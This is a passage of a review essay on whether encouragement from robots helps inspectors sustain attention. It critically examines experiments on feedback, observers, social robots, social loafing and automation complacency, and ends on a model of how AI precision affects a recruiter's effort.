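Robison and colleagues looked for a reason and noticed that they had changed universities between experiments. The participants in the third experiment were students at Notre Dame, a highly selective university, and on average scored more than one standard deviation higher than the first group on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. When the researchers included these scores in their analysis, they found that feedback helped the lowest scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. The same pattern held for sensitivity, hits and false alarms, but not for the criterion.

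This explanation is plausible, because people who already perform well have less to gain. But Robison and colleagues thought of it only after seeing the results. The setting also changed along with the students, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out other differences. Until someone tests the interaction in a single population, the safer conclusion is that feedback after each block slowed the decrement in two experiments but not in a third, which was larger than the second. In older research, Robison and colleagues found many studies in which feedback improved vigilance, several of which showed a smaller decrement, but also at least four in which it did not help.

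They favour the idea that feedback makes people more aware of their own performance. Someone who doesn't notice that she is slipping has no reason to try harder, and she can notice it from a falling score. They cite research by Teo and colleagues, in which soldiers who had trained with feedback on detecting roadside bombs did better in a later test without it, although their performance still declined during the test. They also cite an experiment by Warm and colleagues, in which having people rate their own performance from time to time reduced the decrement about as much as objective feedback did. A robot could use this second finding without knowing where the defects are, by asking the inspector how well she thinks she is doing.

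The evidence against motivation as the explanation is weak. In the third experiment, people who received scores reported no more motivation than people who didn't, but the scores didn't improve their performance either. We can therefore learn little from these ratings about why scores helped in the other two experiments, where the researchers asked about motivation only before the task began. In all three experiments, people who said they were more motivated tended to have higher sensitivity, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.43.

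### Smiles, false scores and praise

Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate the informational and motivational effects of feedback. Their participants watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and pressed a key when the digits were the same or differed by one, which happened about twice a minute. An informational group read whether each response was a hit, a miss or a false alarm, along with their response time. A motivational group saw a smiling face after a hit and an angry face after a miss or a false alarm. Of the three comparison groups, one saw a neutral face after each key press, another saw the word "Saved", and the third received no feedback.

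Only the informational group responded faster than the group without feedback. No form of feedback had a significant effect on hits, false alarms, sensitivity or the criterion. Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback works because of the quality of its information, and that any motivational benefit probably arises because people use the information to set goals.

The informational group was faster than the group with no feedback but not significantly faster than the group that saw smiles and frowns, so the experiment did not show that information works better than motivation. Only the informational group saw their response times, and response time was the only measure that improved with feedback. The faces may not have motivated anyone, since the people who saw them reported no more interest or effort than the others. After exclusions, the study had 119 participants, or about 24 per group,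 which is too few to detect a small benefit. Participants also became faster and more accurate during the task, so the experiment could not test whether either kind of feedback slows a vigilance decrement.

The result is discouraging but indirect evidence about praise. A smile that appears only after a hit gives the inspector information about performance, which praise on a fixed schedule does not. If a smile after every hit made no measurable difference to detection, this experiment gives no reason to expect more from an occasional "well done" unrelated to what the inspector has just done.

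Older experiments with false feedback suggest the opposite. Robison and colleagues cite three studies in which people benefited from feedback that they believed was genuine but was unrelated to their performance. Diaz and Hancock mention another, by Loeb and Schmidt in 1963, in which such feedback helped to prevent responses from slowing. Participants learned nothing from this feedback about what a target looked like, so they must have benefited for another reason, perhaps because they believed someone was tracking their performance.

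Unconditional praise from a robot could work the same way as long as the inspector believed the robot was judging her work. She might stop believing this the first time it praised her for a board she knew she had rushed. False scores have a further disadvantage outside the laboratory, because a good score gives false reassurance to an inspector whose performance is slipping.

The effect of praise could also depend on what is praised. Diaz and Hancock report, from a systematic review with a colleague, that feedback on accuracy tends to improve detection but slow people down, while feedback on speed makes them faster and less accurate. A robot that praised an inspector for getting through the boards quickly might therefore lead her to miss more defects.

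### Observers

Apart from Mackworth, who used a telephone call, few vigilance researchers have studied spoken praise or reproof from a human experimenter. More research exists on people who are simply present during a watch, which is relevant to praise because anyone who praises a person's work has presumably been observing it.

An observer's effect on vigilance seems to depend on whether the observer can tell how well people are doing. In *Feedback effects and social facilitation of vigilance performance* (Klinger, 1969), people did a visual vigilance task alone and alongside a peer, and they did better with the peer only when the peer could see how well they were doing. In *Facilitating Sustained Attention* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2018), 132 people did a 24-minute task. Participants made significantly fewer false alarms when someone was there to evaluate them than when they were alone, but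 the mere presence of another person did not significantly improve their performance. *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2017) had already found fewer false alarms and faster responses when a supervisor was present.

False alarms can fall without any improvement in attention. The inspector in the signal detection example began with 69 hits and 60 false alarms. If a supervisor walks in and she becomes afraid of raising a false alarm, her criterion might rise from 1.5 to 2.0. She would then wrongly reject only about 20 sound boards, but she would also catch only 50 defects, and she would be no better at seeing them. Better discrimination could reduce false alarms by the same amount without making her miss more defects. The reduction that Claypoole and Szalma found could reflect either change or both.

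The direction of the change also matters when designing an encouraging robot. An observer who seems likely to criticise mistakes may make people more cautious about reporting signals, whereas a reminder that the task is important would probably make them less cautious. A robot that both watches and reminds could therefore push the criterion in opposite directions at once, and a researcher who looked only at hits might see no effect.

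In *Socially alerted cognition evoked by a confederate's mere presence* (Steinborn, 2019), people did mental arithmetic, partly alone and partly with another person in the room. The other person's presence alone made them faster and reduced their lapses of attention. However, mental arithmetic keeps people busy, whereas an inspector spends most of her time looking at boards that require no response. This difference suggests that a companion may help people keep going at active work but do less for someone waiting for a rare event.

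Claypoole's dissertation, *Understanding Human Performance and Social Presence*, included experiments on electronic performance monitoring, in which a computer system records how people perform, and on working beside someone who is doing a task at the same time. Both could improve performance on a vigilance task. The benefits did not depend on the task's difficulty, although theories of social facilitation predict that an audience helps with easy tasks and hinders with difficult ones. The monitoring result is promising for robots because it suggests that people respond to observation even when no human is visibly watching them. As with a human observer, though, the improvement could come from higher sensitivity or only from a different criterion.

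The strain of vigilance work may depend on who else is present. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluative social presence can improve vigilance performance*, report that vigilance remains hard and stressful even when an evaluator improves performance. Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*, found that people may perform better and feel less burdened when they work next to someone who is working independently. A robot that seemed busy with its own boards might therefore be less of a strain over eight hours than one that seemed to be grading the inspector.

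These findings also complicate experiments on praise. A robot that says "you are doing a great job" implies that it has been judging the participant's work. If it were compared with a silent robot that appears to notice nothing, the two would differ in apparent evaluation as well as in encouragement. To isolate the effect of encouragement, the silent robot would have to seem equally able to judge the work.

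### No machine to rely on

In all these experiments, the participants had to find every target themselves, so any extra effort went into the task. An inspector with a robot partner can also accept the robot's marks without checking them. If encouragement makes her want to do well, and she thinks that means getting through more boards, she might do this to work faster, and so become more complacent as well as more motivated.

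The feedback that worked in two of Robison and colleagues' experiments could have a different effect when a person works with a robot. Someone who works alone and lets her detection rate fall from 80% to 30% will see the fall in her next score. In the earlier example of 100 defects, the same fall would lower the team's score only from 98% to 93%. Because 93% still looks good, she would have little reason to suspect that she had missed 7 of the 10 defects the robot didn't catch. She would need a separate score for those defects. A factory can calculate that score during a shift only if it already knows where some of them are, for example because it planted them.

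## Experiments in which a robot encourages people who do the task unaided

A 2023 experiment tested a robot's encouragement by varying only what the robot said to people doing a dull task. Forty-eight people from a temporary employment agency spent six minutes dragging grey circles across a screen onto a dark square. Sota, a desktop robot 28 centimetres tall, stood beside the display and commented every 30 seconds. Sixteen participants heard mostly polite encouragement, such as "Your performance is good." Another 16 heard rude versions of the same comments, such as "Your performance is not very good." The rest heard only neutral announcements, such as how much time had passed.

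All the participants heard the robot equally often, so interruption alone cannot explain any difference between the groups.

People in the polite and rude groups dragged significantly more circles in the second half of the task than in the first, while output in the neutral group did not rise significantly. The difference between the groups' changes over time had a p-value of 0.013, which means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time if the comments had no effect. But the groups did not differ in their overall output (p = 0.923). These invented figures show how both results can be true:

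| Comments | Circles in first half | Circles in second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 150 | 153 | 303 |
| Encouraging | 146 | 157 | 303 |

The encouraged people improved by 11 circles and the others by 3, but both groups completed the same total, so the encouraged people must have started more slowly. The comments may have distracted them at first, or the slower workers may have landed in those groups by chance. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the robot was already encouraging people in the first half and the practice session lasted only ten seconds. The result therefore doesn't establish that encouragement improved performance. A longer session might have shown whether the encouraged groups would pull ahead.

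Besides encouraging people, the polite robot gave them performance feedback that could be false. It told them that they seemed to be dragging faster than before, whether or not they were. Only two of its twelve comments depended on what the person had done.

Rude comments left people in a worse mood than polite ones (p = 0.01), made them like the robot less, and did not increase their output.

The same participants then watched a recording of their own work, believing that it showed another person, and chose the comments that this person would hear. People whose robot had been polite chose more polite comments than people whose robot had been rude. They also rated their own performance more favourably against the recording than the rude robot's group did (p = 0.032). The robot's manner had changed how people rated themselves but not how much they produced. Either the praise made people overconfident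 or the rudeness made them doubt themselves. If it was the praise, an inspector who is often praised may become more confident in her work without doing it any better.

### Rivals and companions

Rudeness had a clearer benefit in an experiment on exercise. In *Is this all you can do?* (2021), 24 people did squats in front of a robot trainer that used polite or impolite phrases. They exercised harder with the impolite robot and felt competitive with it. They found the polite robot friendly, but sometimes uncompelling and insincere. The experiment compared two kinds of encouragement, so it does not show whether the polite phrases raised effort at all.

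The researchers who ran the dragging experiment suggest that the task, the wording or the robot could explain why rudeness had no advantage there. Extra effort may also make more difference in squats, because someone dragging circles soon reaches the limit of her hand speed. Being told to try harder probably has an even less direct effect on inspection, because a person can usually do another squat by deciding to, but can't notice a crack that way.

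The feeling of competition could also work against an encouraging robot. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (2019), had 60 people compete with a robot arm at a monotonous task. The person and the robot each counted the letter G in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the bin with the matching number. In each of ten two-minute rounds, the researchers randomly set the robot's speed, so that its final score was usually between 5 and 45, and offered a prize of up to $3.80. People averaged about 20 points. They entered a lottery for the prize, and their chance of winning was

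p = (person's score − robot's score + 50) ÷ 100

Under this rule, each extra point raises the chance of winning by one percentage point however fast the robot is. If people care only about their expected winnings and the effort involved, the robot's speed should make no difference to them. Kshirsagar and colleagues tested a theory in which people also compare the result with what they expected, and feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. For a prize v, the theory gives the value of competing as

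value = −(cost of effort) + pv + p(1 − p)v − λp(1 − p)v

The third term is the expected pleasure of winning when one might have lost. The last term is the expected disappointment of losing when one might have won, and λ is greater than 1 because the disappointment weighs more heavily than the pleasure.

Suppose the prize is $2, λ is 2 and a person has 20 points. Against a slow robot that will finish with 5 points, her chance of winning is 65%, and another point is worth about 2.6 cents to her. Against a fast robot that will finish with 45 points, her chance is 25%, and another point is worth about 1 cent. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would value the point at 2 cents in both cases. The theory therefore predicts that a fast robot will discourage people, because they can soften disappointment by not getting their hopes up.

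Kshirsagar and colleagues found that people scored lower against faster robots (p < 0.005), but the effect was small. The theory also predicts more discouragement when the prize is larger, but the researchers detected no meaningful effect of the prize itself, so it remains uncertain why effort dropped. People's ratings suggest a simpler explanation, since they considered a faster robot more competent, liked it less and felt less confident in their own ability.

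This robot did not encourage anyone, but the results are relevant to robots that do. Praise could strengthen people's belief that effort improves their performance, but seeing a much faster machine could weaken that belief. An inspector might not be convinced by a robot that tells her "you are doing a great job" when it has just scanned ten boards in the time she took to check one.

A robot that works alongside people without trying to beat them may be more helpful. Schneider and Kummert, in *Exercising with a Humanoid Companion is More Effective than Exercising Alone*, had 56 people do five isometric exercises, which involve holding a position without moving. People exercised alone, with a robot instructor, or with a robot companion that did the exercises too. They kept going longest with the companion. The instructor was also a robot, so a robot's presence alone can't explain the companion's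 advantage over it. The result resembles Claypoole and Szalma's finding that people may perform better and feel less burdened beside someone working independently. But it may not apply to inspection work, because an inspector whose attention drifts may not notice that she has stopped trying, while a person holding a difficult position can feel herself weakening and may keep going because her companion has not stopped.

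### Calling distracted people back

Robots can also wait to speak until a person seems to need it. In *Motivating Students' Self-study with Goal Reminder and Emotional Support* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025), students brought their own coursework and studied for two hours beside a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each student first set a specific goal with the robot's help, such as solving three programming problems. The robot then pretended to read a book on a tablet.

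In two of the groups, a remote operator made the robot speak when the student dozed, yawned, used a phone or otherwise seemed distracted. If none of this happened for 30 minutes, the robot spoke anyway. It reminded one group of their goals and gave the other group emotional support, such as "You're making great progress on your reading!" It did not start a conversation with the control group until the session was over.

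The robot delivered 221 messages, 77 of them to students who were distracted at the time. The researchers used video recordings to judge whether students were focused or distracted 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after each message. Students had refocused after 61 of the 77 messages, or 79%. They had refocused after 30 of the 40 goal reminders and 31 of the 37 emotional support messages.

These figures are weak evidence that the robot helped, because people usually finish stretching or put down their phones and go back to work anyway. The researchers coded distraction only around the robot's messages, and the control group received none, so the experiment can't show how often students would have refocused by themselves. If 60% of distractions would have ended within that time anyway, about 46 of the 77 would have ended without the robot, and only 15 would have ended because of it. If the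 natural rate was 80%, the robot made no difference. The operator could have made a comparison possible by noting when the robot would have spoken in the control sessions.

The other 144 messages reached students who were already focused. Judging the robot fairly also requires knowing how often those messages broke a student's concentration. After every message, the robot asked the student to fill in a short survey about it, so each message interrupted the student twice.

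The results for the whole session do include the control group, and they show no benefit. Students met or exceeded their goals in 16 of 21 cases with the quiet robot, 18 of 26 with goal reminders and 20 of 27 with emotional support (p = 0.88). Self-rated concentration and productivity did not differ significantly either. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also recruited the control group separately and paid its members $20 instead of $40.

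Cho and colleagues put more weight on their finding that students who treated the robot as a social companion, for example by thanking it or asking about its book, were more likely to reach their goals. But the researchers looked for this behaviour both while students set their goals and at the end of the session. Success could have caused the friendliness, since a student who has just finished her homework may be in a better mood to thank a robot.

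The goal reminders may have worked by making students feel accountable. In interviews, several described this feeling, and one said that the robot seemed to be staring at her and judging her. If so, a robot that only appeared to watch students might have kept them working as well as one that reminded them of their goals. The result would then belong with the earlier experiments on human evaluators.

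A robot that used instruments to detect inattention had less success. In *Social robots in learning scenarios* (2022), Charpentier, Chetouani and colleagues had 16 adults listen to a short story by Guy de Maupassant in two parts of four to five minutes each. During one part, a Nao robot stood still and silent. During the other, it adopted an attentive posture or made a remark such as "I like this story" when a camera detected head movements or when an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, suggested that the listener's mind was wandering.

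Listeners reported being less absorbed in the story when the robot reacted (p = 0.019). They understood the story about equally well in both conditions, and their average EEG scores did not differ. The scores were also no better in the five seconds after a reaction than in the five seconds before it (p = 0.928). Attention often recovers without help, so the scores should have improved somewhat even if the robot did not help. The lack of improvement suggests that the EEG score may have been a poor measure of attention, in which case the robot often spoke at the wrong moments.

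The first part of the story was harder to follow than the second. This probably added noise without favouring either condition, because half the participants began with the active robot and half with the inactive one. But before the active condition, the robot told participants that it would react to inattention and asked them to be as attentive as they could. The reduced absorption could therefore come from knowing that a machine was monitoring them, as well as from its remarks.

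In interviews, two listeners said they had tried to ignore the robot to concentrate, and one had felt judged or scolded. Three had tried to stay focused so that it would not react. For those three, the threat of an interruption may have worked better than an actual one. One person deliberately stopped paying attention to test the system. An inspector who hears a robot's remarks all day would have time to learn any of these responses.

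### Warm words and useful information

A robot that people enjoy looking at can draw their attention away from the task. In *Exploring task and social engagement in companion social robots*, Ravandi, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked 58 engineering students to memorise the positions of white cells on a grid. Furhat, a robot that communicates through speech, facial expressions and head movements, sat beside them. It reacted to every answer and gave a longer comment after each block of eight trials. One group heard how many answers they had got right, and some praise. Another group heard remarks about feelings, such as a hope that they were still happy playing and a question about how they felt about their results. The rest heard a mix of both.

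Because the first longer comment came only after the first block, that block provides the baseline that the dragging experiment lacked.

| Comments after each block | Accuracy before the first comment | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About performance | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| About feelings | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 71.0% | 73.9% |

Students who heard about their feelings were significantly less accurate in the later blocks than students who heard about their performance (p = 0.02). They also made eye contact with the robot in more trials. Ravandi and colleagues link the lower accuracy to this greater social engagement. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary eye contact separately. Students also looked at the robot more often after wrong answers than after right ones, so poor performance may have caused some of the eye contact.

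Furhat gave comments to everyone, so the experiment can't show whether comments about feelings did harm or comments about performance helped. Ravandi and colleagues cite earlier research in which minimal feedback from the same robot did not worsen performance compared with no feedback. The emotional comments also required more from the students than ordinary praise would, because the robot asked a question and waited for an answer. An inspector could ignore "keep it up" and continue working, but would have to stop to discuss her feelings.

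The memory task included a small detection task. Blue cells appeared two to four times in each trial, and students had to press the space bar within two seconds. Each group caught between 86% and 98% of the cells on average, with no significant difference between the kinds of comment. This is the closest the experiment came to measuring vigilance, but the targets were so frequent and the hit rates so high that there was little room for encouragement to help.

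All these robots used scripted remarks. A language model can respond to what a person has just done, which might make its encouragement more convincing. *Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025) used a language model called Vicuna to give a humanoid robot either an agreeable personality or a snarky, uninterested one. The 63 participants had 30 seconds to draw each of 12 objects on a touchscreen while the robot commented and tried to guess the object. Between rounds they could talk to the robot freely.

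People liked the agreeable robot much better, rating it 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the disagreeable one. But the agreeable robot correctly guessed an average of 6.6 of their drawings, compared with 6.4 for the disagreeable robot (p = 0.522), and the two groups reported similar motivation. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a small one.

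Becker and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an agreeable robot may help some people, because participants who considered their robot more agreeable tended to score higher. But the higher scores could easily have led to the higher ratings. The agreeable robot gave a thumbs-up and looked happy when it guessed correctly, so people whose drawings it recognised saw more of its pleasant behaviour. The comparison between the groups, which is better evidence, showed no benefit.

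The score is also an imperfect measure of human effort, because a separate neural network recognised the drawings and a person could draw carefully and still get no point. Participants were not entirely unaided, but they had no reason to check the robot's guesses because they already knew what they were drawing. A current model could hold a better conversation than Vicuna, which dates from 2023, but that would not make the task more like inspection.

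*Robots improved student motivation and helped them perform better*, an article in Norwegian SciTech News, describes a pilot experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) with a task that resembles inspection. Fifteen people searched for objects, such as a basket in a forest or a blue car, in pictures that appeared for ten seconds each. They wore eye-tracking glasses and received constant feedback from either a human assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot about as tall as a six-year-old. The feedback could be positive, neutral or negative.

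On average, people performed somewhat better when the feedback came from the robot, except when negative feedback came at the end of the task. The researchers had expected the human to have more influence. But the experiment compared two sources of feedback, so it does not show that people searched better with Pepper than with no feedback. With 15 participants and several combinations of source, tone and order, the exception for negative feedback could be due to chance. The researchers treat the work as a prototype for larger studies.

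Ahmed, Giuliani and Bremner (2024), in *Influencing Human Performance*, tested praise on a similar visual task with far more people. They recruited 200 participants online and asked them to count how many boxes in a picture contained a particular shape. One group watched videos in which Vector, a palm-sized robot, praised them aloud. Another group saw it express approval through movements, facial expressions and sounds. A third group read similar praise as text without seeing the robot, and a fourth received only instructions from the robot. The praise came after every three puzzles, whether or not the answers were correct.

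Performance did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.770), and neither did participants' workload ratings. The puzzles were easy, so many participants had little room to improve. Some also realised the experiment was about the robot's influence on them. People also have little reason to believe that anyone is judging their work when a prerecorded video plays "well done" after a careless guess.

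Ahmed and colleagues excluded 39 people who had scored below 75% or spent less than eight seconds on each puzzle. This could hide a real benefit of encouragement, because these might be the people it helps. If praise raised someone's score from 70% to 78%, she would stay in the analysis and lower her group's average, while a similar person in another group would be excluded. This probably did not happen on a large scale, because each group of 50 lost between 8 and 11 people. If praise had made many careless people careful, the praised groups should have lost noticeably fewer.

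### A social presence during a vigilance task

Only one of these research teams gave people a task designed to measure vigilance, and it did not test encouragement. In *Does the Presence of Social Agents Improve Cognitive Performance on a Vigilance Task?* (2015), Mandell, Smith and three colleagues asked whether a more humanlike companion would help people sustain their attention. In a first experiment, people rated how far a human, a robot and a nonsocial object had minds, emotions and preferences, and they attributed more of a mind to those that looked more human. The researchers then found that how much of a mind people attributed to the agent did not influence their performance on a vigilance task.

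This fits the research on human observers, in which an observer's mere presence did little for vigilance and evaluation did more. A robot may need to seem able to judge the work, not just have a face, before its presence helps an inspector. But the experiment tested only whether appearance matters, so it doesn't show that a robot that evaluated people or spoke to them would also fail to help.

Other attention tasks have produced more favourable results. Ravandi and colleagues cite an experiment with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring what the word says, such as "red" printed in blue. People controlled their attention better when a Nao robot was present, most of all when the robot was social. But the Stroop task keeps people busy, as did the mental arithmetic that went better with a human companion, so a robot that helps people resist an immediate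 distraction may not help them wait for a rare defect.

### From short tasks to a shift

The experiments also differ from inspection in how long they lasted, what they counted as success, and whether they included people who heard no encouragement.

| Experiment | Time on the task | Measure of success | Comparison without encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging circles | 6 minutes | Circles dragged | Neutral comments |
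| Cho and colleagues | 2 hours | Students' own goals | Quiet robot, with separate recruitment and lower pay |
| Charpentier and colleagues | 4 to 5 minutes per condition | Comprehension and absorption | Inactive robot |
| Ravandi and colleagues | 24 memory trials | Correct locations | None |
| Becker and colleagues | About 16 minutes | Drawings the robot recognised | None |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 15 to 20 minutes in all | Puzzles solved | Robot giving only instructions |

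At the rate used in the dragging experiment, an inspector would hear 960 comments in an eight-hour shift. The last hundred seem unlikely to affect her as the first twelve did. Cho and colleagues' robot spoke about four times in two hours, which would be more bearable over a whole day. However, the researchers caution that students may have rated it highly because it was new to them, and that the presence of a camera may have motivated people. Novelty and recording could inflate the results of every group in an experiment, and novelty could also make encouragement look more effective than it would be once people were used to it.

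Longer sessions would not be enough if researchers continued to measure output. Suppose an inspector normally checks 2,000 boards a week, of which 20 are defective, and finds 16 of those. Encouragement makes her work faster, so she checks 2,500 boards, of which 25 are defective, and finds 18. Her output has risen by 25% and she catches two more defective boards, but she misses 7 instead of 4. Working faster was the only aim in the dragging experiment, so by that standard her result would be a success.

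Measuring detection takes much more data when targets are rare. In Ravandi and colleagues' detection task, blue cells appeared at least twice in every trial, so each student provided dozens of chances to measure a hit. If a defect appears on one board in 100, an inspector has to check 1,000 boards to provide ten such chances. Short experiments with frequent responses are therefore attractive, but they leave out the long, empty intervals in which attention tends to fail.

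In one of these experiments, Cho and colleagues asked students whether they would rely on the robot for future study sessions. Students who had received goal reminders agreed more strongly than the control group (median ratings of 6 and 4, p = 0.006), although the full trust scale showed no significant difference. "Rely" here meant wanting the robot's help to stay motivated, since it had given the students no answers to accept or check.

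Someone can depend on a robot's encouragement and still check all of its work. Deepti Mishra, who led the NTNU pilot, acknowledged to Norwegian SciTech News that people could become too dependent on technology to perform well, and compared this to pupils who expect a teacher to hold their hands. To test for that kind of dependence, researchers could stop the encouragement halfway through a session, as Robison and colleagues did with scores, and see whether performance falls below that of people who never received it. To test for overreliance, they would also need the robot to do part of the inspection and miss some of the defects.

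## Experiments on how effort changes when a machine shares the task

In an experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, which took about 90 minutes. For 20 of them, red marks showed the defects that Panda, an industrial robot arm, had supposedly found. Panda missed a few defects and gave no encouragement. The other 22 students saw no marks and believed Panda was inspecting different boards. Everyone could hear the robot working behind a partition, so its presence alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

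The researchers blurred the pictures so that participants could see clearly only inside a small square they moved with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture in the first quarter of the session to about 11 seconds in the last. Neither the area uncovered (p = 0.395) nor the time taken (p = 0.708) differed significantly between the groups.

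Each quarter of the session contained 24 defects. Panda marked all of them in the first three quarters and missed five in the last, so it found 94.8% overall. Students who had the robot's marks found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, and students without marks found 4.23. In total, students with the marks missed 34 of 100 opportunities to find a defect and students without them missed 17 of 110, so the miss rate was roughly twice as high with the marks.

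The evidence for this difference is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Cymek and colleagues also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on human–robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, so different kinds of students may have signed up for each.

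The experiment also cannot show when the students' attention began to slip. The robot missed nothing on the first 240 boards, so there is no early detection rate to compare with the late one. The students may have stopped looking carefully as soon as they saw the robot's first correct marks, or they may have grown careless after an hour of seeing them. A reminder before the shift that the task is important might help in the first case, and a prompt to refocus late in the shift might help in the second.

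Cymek and colleagues think the students looked at the defects without noticing them. They cite an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people opened the information they needed to catch an automated aid's mistake, missed the mistake anyway, and could not say afterwards what the information had been. They also cite a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display of the aircraft's flight mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. This interpretation fits the results, but Cymek and colleagues did not measure mental effort. They inferred from the increase in missed defects that effort had fallen, and they suggest using EEG to check.

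### Loafing, complacency or rare defects

Every measure of effort in the experiment was the same in both groups. The paper's interpretation of the result as a sign of social loafing therefore depends on a drop in mental effort that the experiment did not measure.

The best support for the loafing explanation comes from human teams. According to the robot paper, Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, she checked less often over time and missed more defects than someone working alone. But complacency would produce the same result, because a reliable colleague gives people the same reason to stop checking as a reliable machine. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change something that should affect only loafing, such as whether anyone can tell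 which defects the inspector found herself. Cymek and colleagues did not vary this.

Some details count against each explanation. Students who had the robot's marks felt as responsible for the task as the others did, which is odd if they had left the work to a partner. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency applies mainly to people whose other tasks compete for their attention, but these students had only one task.

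A simpler possible explanation is that unmarked defects were rare. Students without marks saw a defective board in about one of every four pictures, whereas students with marks saw 240 boards without any unmarked defects. The second group had no reason to expect one on the next board and may have become less willing to report anything doubtful. The paper does not give the number of sound boards each group reported as defective, so it is unclear whether these students changed their criterion for reporting a defect or became less able to detect one.

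An extra group could have tested whether the rarity of the defects explained the loss. The researchers could have erased all the defects that Panda found and given the resulting boards to people who worked without marks. Those people would also have seen no defects until the last quarter. If they too had found only 3.3 of the five, rarity would be enough to explain the loss, without trust in the robot or teamwork with it.

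There is little other research on loafing with machines, and its results are inconsistent. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) in which people put cotton balls into gift bags alone and with a human or robot partner. They filled as many bags and made as few mistakes with a partner as without one, but those who worked with the robot tended to say they had tried less. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, performance fell but reported effort did not.

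Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, had 102 people solve a work task online with help from a text-based assistant. They concluded that people tended to loaf and gave up some responsibility to the assistant. They also cite a finding from virtual teams of humans that trust in a colleague's competence reduced loafing, while trust based on emotional ties tended to increase it. If the same is true of machines, a robot whose encouragement wins people's affection may make them work less hard than one that only proves reliable.

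### A warning panel with no social role

People also miss more even when the machine is nothing like a teammate. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft for a little over an hour. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a text panel that showed when a gauge or a map point needed a response. The experimenters warned these students that the panel could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

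| Events | With the panel | Without the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the panel announced correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 that the panel failed to announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed | No instruction to follow |

Students with the panel made omission errors on 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the panel also made commission errors on 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong. They still scored higher overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7.

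When asked afterwards, these students guessed on average that the panel had announced 81% of events, while the true figure was 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated it. Making the inspector more sceptical of her robot might therefore not be enough to make her check its work.

The experiment also offers some evidence on whether loafing or complacency is the better explanation. If the panel had simply let students shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. They may have withdrawn some of that attention from the task altogether, as loafing would predict. Students who said the panel let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, they answered these questions after the flight, and someone who has just relied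 on a panel for an hour may describe it that way whatever their motives were. Errors were also related to how often people thought the panel failed, but the report gives opposite directions for this relationship in its table and its text.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether having a second person would help. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, all with the panel. On average, they missed 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the 6 wrong instructions. Flying in pairs made no significant difference to either result.

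That is surprising, because two independent observers should catch far more than one. If each person misses 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of 6) and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of 6. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they may not have watched much. Or both people may have waited for the panel to announce events, and so missed the same ones. A robot that only keeps the inspector company might add equally little.

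Professional pilots seem to make these errors too. Skitka mentions a companion simulation at NASA in which even two-person crews made them. No pilots in that study flew alone or without automation, so it can't show how much the automation or the second pilot changed their performance.

### Whether better AI lowers effort

If people economise on effort when a machine is good, they should try harder when it is worse. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, builds this idea into a model of a recruiter who gets advice from an AI. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Its precision is a. When a is 1 the scores are pure noise, and as a grows, good candidates' scores gather near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0. If half the candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

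P = s^(a − 1) ÷ [s^(a − 1) + (1 − s)^(a − 1)]

The recruiter can go along with the score or pay an effort cost C to learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she makes the effort only when P lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, she investigates unless the score already makes her at least 80% sure. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates she investigates | Accuracy of her decisions |
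|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

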